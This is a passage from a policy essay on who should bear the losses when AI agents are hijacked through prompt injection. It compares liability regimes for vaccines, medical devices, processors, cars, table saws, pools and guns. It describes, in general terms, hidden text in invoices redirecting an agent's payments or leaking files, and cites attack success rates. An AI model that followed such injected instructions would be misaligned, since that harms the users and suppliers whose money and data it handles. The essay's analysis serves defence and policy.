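None of the payment rules would compensate a supplier whose confidential prices leaked. A bank can refund stolen money, and sometimes trace it, but it isn't involved when an agent emails a file to a stranger.

### Data that would decide between the rules

Whether banks or agent makers should bear the losses depends on what each can prevent and at what cost. A bank could run simulated hijackings, mixed with ordinary agent payments, through its fraud software and count the thefts it stopped and the honest payments it delayed. It could then repeat the test with the user's original instruction attached. If the bank caught most of the thefts only with that instruction, the law could shift more of the loss to makers that failed to supply it. Makers could test their own checks on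 the same attacks.

Regulators could also introduce a rule in stages, with some makers starting to reimburse customers a year before similar makers do. Researchers could then compare losses between the two groups, which was impossible with the British rule. Regulators should record how many customers in each group switch off safeguards, to see whether reimbursement makes them careless. They should also count thefts through foreign accounts and cryptocurrency, to see whether thieves have just switched to those channels.

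A third set of figures, drawn from real disputes, would measure how often logs and mandates establish whether a payment exceeded the user's instructions. If they usually do, the law can divide losses according to what the user authorised. If they seldom do, a fixed split like the British one would be cheaper and quicker, even though it sometimes charges a firm that did nothing wrong. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the reimbursement rule for December 2026. The regulator could use that consultation to propose that firms record whether a person or an agent started each disputed payment.

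## How other products with irremovable hazards were governed

Lawmakers have tolerated several hazards, including payment fraud, because nobody could remove them. Vaccines injure a few recipients, attackers can exploit pacemakers and computer processors, and power saws cut off fingers. Legal responses have ranged from near-complete immunity for the manufacturer to liability for selling the product at all.

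### Vaccines

Vaccines work by provoking the immune system, and no manufacturer can guarantee that nobody will react badly. In the 1970s and 1980s, American parents blamed the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, for disabilities in their children. Families filed nine product liability suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 led to a national vaccine shortage.

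Congress responded in 1986 by protecting vaccine manufacturers from most lawsuits and, in exchange, creating a no-fault compensation scheme for injured people, financed by a tax on each dose that is now 75 cents. A claimant files a petition against the health secretary instead of suing the manufacturer, and a court officer called a special master decides it. An official table lists the covered vaccines, their known injuries and how soon each injury should appear. If the claimant's injury is on the table and began in time, the government must pay unless it proves that something else caused the injury. For any other injury, the claimant must prove that the vaccine caused it. She doesn't have to show that the vaccine was defective in either case. After the decision, she can accept the award or reject it and sue.

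Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a DTP vaccination as a baby in 1992. After a special master rejected the family's petition, her parents sued the manufacturer for not using a safer design. The Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 bars all such claims over side effects. The Act protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the vaccine was properly made and labelled. Justice Scalia reasoned that leaving out the harmful ingredient could always have avoided the side effect, so "unavoidable" must mean unavoidable for the design the manufacturer sold. The dissenting justices would have asked whether there was a feasible alternative that kept the vaccine's cost and usefulness.

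That reading would favour makers of AI agents if a legislature copied the Act's wording. Hijacking is unavoidable for an invoice agent designed to pay any account it reads about, so its maker would be immune even if a locked supplier list would have prevented the loss cheaply. Scalia could point to other pressures on vaccine design, including a regulator that can revoke a vaccine's licence, but AI agents don't need a licence.

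The scheme has paid many people, but slowly. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), from the agency that helps run it, lists 30,096 petitions filed by 1 August 2026. Of those decided, 13,310 were compensated and 13,360 were dismissed, and the scheme has paid out about $5.6 billion. From 2006 to 2024, it compensated roughly one person per million doses distributed. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, so the share of claims involving a true vaccine injury may be lower than the share compensated.

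Congress wanted special masters to decide most vaccine injury petitions within 240 days, but they take two to three years on average. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), claimants filed 1,301 petitions in the 2025 fiscal year, 62% more than ten years earlier, and more than 3,400 were pending when the year ended. The law still allows only eight special masters. Lawyers' fees and costs made up 31% of the program's spending that year. The program pays them on top of awards, and lawyers may not charge their clients anything more.

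No-fault schemes can also pay almost nobody. Claims over COVID-19 vaccines go to a separate programme with stricter rules on evidence and a one-year filing deadline. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 14,760 claims, 7,855 denials and 90 payments as of 1 June. In the main scheme, much depends on the table, which the health secretary can change. In 2017 the secretary added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections. A rule published in January 2021 removed them, and a later decision cancelled the removal. The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began a new initiative on vaccine injuries in October 2026, as Aboulenein reports in *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries*. A fund for people harmed by hijacked agents would need its own table, and victims and agent makers would both lobby whoever controlled it.

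The tax would be harder to set for agents than for vaccines, because attackers can learn to succeed more often, while studying a vaccine does not make reactions to it more common. In the earlier example, 10 million agent sessions a day led to five hijackings costing $40,000 each, so a tax of two cents a session would cover the losses. If the attack success rate rose from 0.5% to the 18.21% that a stronger attacker achieved in coding tests, the tax would have to rise to 73 cents. A flat tax would also charge careless makers the same as careful ones, though a legislature could vary it with test results.

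The case for immunity from liability is also weaker for agents than for vaccines. Vaccination helps protect unvaccinated people, and Congress feared losing the last manufacturer. An agent that processes invoices mainly benefits the company that uses it, and many firms are willing to sell one.

### Medical devices

A doctor can adjust a modern pacemaker by radio instead of by surgery, but the radio link gives an attacker a way in. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, accepts that some of this risk will remain. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* overview states that "threats and vulnerabilities cannot be eliminated".

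*Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), a nonbinding FDA guidance document, describes how manufacturers should decide which weaknesses to tolerate. For each weakness it learns of, a manufacturer should consider how easily someone could exploit it and how badly a patient could be hurt, from temporary discomfort to death. It then labels the risk "controlled" if what remains after all safeguards is acceptably low, and "uncontrolled" if it is not. Where nobody can estimate the chance of an attack, the FDA prefers a scoring system, but the manufacturer may instead assume that an attack will happen and judge by the harm alone. David C's advice to assume that an attacker can use all of an agent's tools has much the same effect.

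The label determines what happens next. A manufacturer can deal with a controlled risk through routine updates and generally need not report them. It has to reduce an uncontrolled risk as quickly as possible and report it to the FDA. The FDA does not intend to enforce the reporting duty if all of these conditions hold:

- The manufacturer knows of no death or serious harm from the weakness.
- Within 30 days of learning of it, the manufacturer has told customers, suggested interim protections and planned a remedy.
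- Within 60 days, it has distributed a fix that makes the remaining risk acceptable.
- It belongs to a group that shares information about threats.

When a manufacturer cannot feasibly fix a medical device, it can rely on a "compensating control" outside the device, such as having hospitals disconnect the device from their networks. This control can be permanent if it reduces the risk enough.

In March 2019 the FDA advised patients to keep using Medtronic heart implants despite security flaws in their wireless link. In June it advised patients to switch from certain Medtronic insulin pumps, which also had security flaws, to better-protected models. Much of the difference is probably because replacing an implant usually requires surgery, while patients wear pumps outside the body and can swap them.

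Congress later gave the FDA firmer powers. Since March 2023, the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* has required anyone seeking permission to sell a device that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for handling weaknesses and a list of the device's software components. The manufacturer must also supply regular patches for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities", and faster ones for critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks. The word "unacceptable" implies that a manufacturer may leave some known weaknesses in place. Europe's Cyber Resilience Act, which bars "known exploitable vulnerabilities", leaves that point open to interpretation.

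In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026), the FDA applied its security objectives to devices containing AI and told manufacturers to treat attacks on known weaknesses as reasonably foreseeable failures. It did not prescribe particular technical measures (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*). Older devices are a large gap, because a device submitted before March 2023 is exempt from the new requirements unless its manufacturer applies to change it (Healthcare IT News, *It's time FDA and CISA update their medical device agreement, says GAO*).

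The FDA knows of no injuries or deaths from attacks on the weaknesses described in its published alerts. Hospital incident data do not show that criminals commonly exploit medical devices, according to *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The FDA's rules may partly explain this record, but thieves also have little to gain from tampering with a stranger's insulin pump. Because a thief could gain $40,000 by attacking an invoice agent, the record of medical devices is only weak evidence that the same approach would contain attacks on agents.

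The method still transfers easily as a way of sorting risks. An agent that can pay only listed accounts would probably count as controlled, and one that can pay anybody would not. A phone call before the first payment to each new account could serve as the compensating control. Microsoft took five months to repair EchoLeak, which would have missed the FDA's 60-day limit unless customers had received other adequate protection in the meantime.

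A regulator for agents would have to define harm more broadly than the FDA, which does not count the loss of confidential information as patient harm. In one of the FDA's examples, a flaw that lets an unauthorised person view patients' health information, but not alter it, is a controlled risk. By that standard, an agent's leak of a supplier's price list would not count as harm.

### Processors

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that together affected almost every modern processor. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small store of recently used data.

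When a program checks whether a user is allowed to see a piece of data before fetching it, the processor may fetch the data while the check is still running. An attacker who fails the check never receives the data directly, but the fetch leaves a trace in the processor's cache. Cached data arrives faster than other data, so the attacker can work out what the processor fetched by timing later requests.

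Processors are fast largely because they guess ahead, so manufacturers could not simply turn this off, just as developers cannot make a model ignore the documents it reads. Software updates blocked Meltdown, and Intel built protection into later chips. Spectre turned out to have many variants. In 2022 Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich found one, Retbleed, that defeated a widely used defence. In their tests, the fixes for Retbleed slowed processors by 14% to 39%.

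No special rule governed who should bear these costs. Buyers sued Intel, arguing that they had paid too much for chips that were either insecure or, once patched, slower than advertised. A federal court in Oregon dismissed the combined cases for good in 2022, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal the next year. The buyers struggled mainly to show that Intel had deceived them or treated them unfairly. Google's researchers had told Intel about the flaws only in June 2017, so people who had bought chips earlier had difficulty showing that Intel had hidden a known flaw. Keeping a flaw secret while engineers prepare a repair is also normal practice.

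Prompt injection is so well publicised that an agent maker could hardly plead ignorance of it, and a buyer would struggle to claim that the maker had concealed it. The buyer would have a stronger case by pointing to something specific, such as a misleading attack rate or a missing safeguard.

Processors vulnerable to Spectre are technically one of the closest precedents. The flaw comes from the same feature that makes the product useful, it affects many brands, and each repair reduces performance somewhat, as CaMeL's restrictions do for agents. But exploiting Spectre takes skill and usually requires running code on the victim's machine, often to recover only fragments of its memory, and documented criminal use is rare. Anyone can attempt a prompt injection by putting a sentence in an invoice, and a successful attack can send money directly to the attacker. Legal tolerance of Spectre therefore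 shows that buyers will accept an incurable flaw when few of them suffer losses from it.

### Cars

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles for repair.

In *Flynn v. FCA*, car owners sued although nobody had hacked their own cars, arguing that they would have paid less if they had known about the weakness. A federal court can hear a case only if the claimant has suffered an actual or imminent injury, and in 2022 an appeals court held that the owners had offered no evidence of one. In 2017, an appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar suit, *Cahen v. Toyota*, against Toyota, Ford and General Motors. The trial judge in that case had found the risk of hacking speculative and the claim of overpayment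 inadequately supported.

Neither ruling would stop the invoice company from suing, because it has lost $40,000. But people exposed to flaws like EchoLeak who know of no loss would face the same obstacle in federal court. Litigation therefore puts little pressure on makers as long as researchers keep finding the flaws before criminals do. The Jeep repair came from a recall, and no American regulator has the equivalent power over AI agents in general.

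Motor insurance is a useful precedent for AI agents because careful drivers still crash, and many could not pay for the injuries they cause. Britain has required drivers to insure against injuring others since the Road Traffic Act 1930, and most American states now have similar rules. The insurance protects people who had no say in who drives or how well. A supplier similarly has no say in whether its customer uses an AI agent.

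Britain adapted its motor insurance system for cars that drive themselves. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate people injured in an accident the car causes while driving itself, so an injured pedestrian does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who is legally responsible. If the policyholder made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an essential safety update, the policy can exclude the policyholder's own injuries but not a pedestrian's. The insurer may be able to reclaim the pedestrian's compensation from the policyholder.

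A similar law for agents would have the company's insurer pay the supplier promptly and then pursue the agent's maker, using logs and technical experts the supplier lacks. It would need to cover more than injury and property damage, the only losses the car law covers. It should also mention hijacking expressly. Under the 2018 Act, a car is driving itself only if no individual is controlling it, so an insurer might argue that a car under a hacker's remote control does not qualify. The insurer of a hijacked agent would have reason to argue the same.

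The British rule has hardly been tested, since few self-driving cars are on the roads. Ordinary motor insurance has a long track record, but it depends on crashes being mostly independent, whereas one piece of hidden text may fool many agents at once.

### Table saws

A table saw needs an exposed blade to cut wood, and that blade can also cut the user's hands. American emergency departments treat roughly 30,000 blade injuries from table saws a year. Around 2000 an inventor, Stephen Gass, developed SawStop, which runs a small electrical signal through the blade. When skin touches the blade, the signal changes and a brake stops the blade within milliseconds, so the user gets a nick instead of an amputation. Gass offered the technology to the large manufacturers, but they did not adopt it.

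Carlos Osorio badly injured his hand in 2005 on a Ryobi saw that sold for less than $200. His employer had bought it, so Osorio had not chosen a cheap saw over a safe one. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies*, he argued that the saw was defective because it lacked a device like SawStop. The manufacturer replied that the device would make the saw heavier and considerably more expensive, and that Osorio was really attacking all inexpensive portable saws. A jury awarded him $1.5 million. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict, holding that the jury could balance the added cost and weight against the injuries the design would prevent.

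The saw case is the best precedent for the invoice company's argument that the agent's maker should have locked the supplier list. The saw's manufacturer lost even though the brake would have raised the price and most of its rivals had also left it out.

The comparison is less helpful for judging whether a safeguard will keep working. Saw blades don't change to defeat the brake, so a brake that worked in a thousand tests will probably work in the next accident. A filter against hidden text can do well for a year and then fail against a new attack. Past tests are a better guide to how a payment system that rejects unlisted accounts will perform, as they are with the brake.

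Liability did not quickly lead manufacturers to adopt the safer design as standard. In 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal regulator, proposed requiring new table saws to limit blade injuries, but eight years later it had still not adopted the rule. One objection was that SawStop held the important patents, so the rule might have given it a monopoly. A law requiring a particular defence for agents could create the same problem.

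### Pools and guns

A design claim like Osorio's requires an alternative design. In *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), New Jersey's highest court considered a product that might not have had one. Gary O'Brien dived into a shallow above-ground swimming pool, his hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom, and his head struck it. The court held that even if no safer liner existed, a jury could find the pool defective because its risks outweighed its usefulness. Lawyers call this product-category liability, because the manufacturer can avoid it only by ceasing to sell the product.

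Under that rule, an agent maker could not defend itself by proving that nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection. A jury could decide that a general assistant with access to a person's email, files and bank account is not worth the danger. Few courts have followed *O'Brien*, largely because judges think legislatures should decide which products people may buy. New Jersey's legislature mostly reversed the rule in 1987. The state now generally protects a manufacturer if no practical safer design existed, except for extremely dangerous products with little or no use. A popular email assistant would probably not fall within that exception.

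In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun manufacturers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. One exception allows claims over defective designs, but not if the shooting was a deliberate criminal act, which the law treats as the sole cause of the harm. In 2025 the Supreme Court relied on the Act to block a suit by Mexico, which accused American manufacturers of helping to arm drug cartels. Another exception covers firms that knowingly break laws on sales or marketing. Connecticut's highest court used it to let families of the Sandy Hook school shooting victims sue Remington over its advertising, and the company's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

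A legal shield like the one gun makers have would be very valuable to agent makers, since a criminal causes every malicious hijacking. If the law treated the thief as the sole cause, the invoice company would lose its lawsuit even if a trivial check would have saved its money. Unlike vaccine manufacturers, gun makers did not have to finance a compensation fund in exchange for their protection, so victims who cannot sue usually rely on insurance or general crime-victim funds.

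Guns differ from agents in who controls the product. A gunman uses a weapon that does what its manufacturer intended, while the thief in the invoice case makes someone else's agent do something that neither its maker nor its owner wants. A faulty lock is a better comparison because resisting criminals is part of what the buyer is paying for.

### How the precedents compare

The table separates the invoice agent from a general assistant because the assistant has no obvious safer version that does the same work.

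| Product | Who benefits | Who is hurt | Is there an adversary? | Can losses strike many at once? | Does a safer design exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Patients and people around them | A few patients | No | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Medical devices | Patients | Patients | Yes, but attacks are rare | Yes, across one model | Often, in newer devices |
| Processors | Owners and users | Owners and users | Yes | Yes | Partly, at a cost in speed |
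| Cars | Owners and passengers | Occupants and strangers | Only in hacking | Only in hacking | Yes for known software flaws, not for every crash |
| Table saws | Owners | Users, including employees | No | No | Yes, but heavier and dearer |
| Above-ground pools | Owners and guests | Swimmers | No | No | None clearly shown in *O'Brien* |
| Guns | Owners | Owners and strangers | Yes, often the person holding it | No | For some accidents, hardly for crime |
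| Invoice agent | The company | The company and its suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a cost in staff time |
| General assistant | The user | The user and people in the user's files | Yes | Yes | Only with a large loss of usefulness |

A feature that an earlier product shares with AI agents matters only if it helps explain why a rule was chosen or why it worked. Processors share the most features with both kinds of agent, but that alone does not make them the best precedent. The suits against Intel depended on whether the company had misled its customers, and none of these features affects that question.

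The choice between liability and immunity depends most on whether a safer design exists. Osorio won his saw case because he could point to one. The vaccine bargain is easiest to defend where manufacturers cannot make a much safer product and society badly needs them to keep producing. The invoice agent is therefore much closer to the saw than to the vaccine. The choice is harder for the general assistant, and the FDA's approach fits it better because the FDA judges whether the remaining danger is acceptable for a particular use, without requiring a perfect alternative.

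Whether insurance should be compulsory depends mainly on who is hurt. A company that risks only its own money can decide whether to insure. But if a company's agent can leak suppliers' secrets, the argument for compulsory motor insurance applies, provided the law also makes the company or its insurer liable for leaks.

Every precedent is a less reliable forecast when there is an adversary, because a new method of attack can make last year's figures worthless. One attack may also hit many customers. Together, these are a strong reason not to copy a scheme whose funding assumes a stable rate of harm. They are a much weaker reason to reject the saw rule, because a court can decide whether a locked supplier list was worth its cost without knowing exactly how many thieves will attack.

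### Who picks the precedents

People can support almost any rule for AI agents by choosing the right product to compare them to. A lawyer for agent makers would cite vaccines and guns, a victim's lawyer would cite saws and swimming pools, and an insurer would probably cite cars.

Even a fair-minded selection of comparisons tends to favour products that survived. Vaccines, cars and processors are still on sale, so their histories suggest that society can learn to live with an irremovable hazard. Lawn darts rarely appear in these comparisons. The weighted metal tip that made the dart stick in the grass could also pierce a child's skull. After several children died and warnings failed to prevent further injuries, the United States banned the darts in 1988. Products that injure people without leading to a famous case or a special statute are also easy to overlook.

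Reported lawsuits are also a skewed sample because most claims settle, and a single verdict can be mistaken for a rule. Osorio won, but the court decided only that a jury could reasonably find the saw defective, which left other juries free to disagree. In *Stollings v. Ryobi*, another case about a saw without the brake, the jury found for the manufacturer, but an appeals court ordered a new trial in 2013 because the manufacturer's lawyer had argued improperly and the judge had made errors.

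It would be sounder for researchers to select products by the features in the table before looking at outcomes. They could list every product with a determined adversary, losses that can strike many people at once and a safer but costlier alternative design. The list would include products that governments banned and products that nobody sued over. Researchers would then record which rule each product received and how many people it went on to harm.
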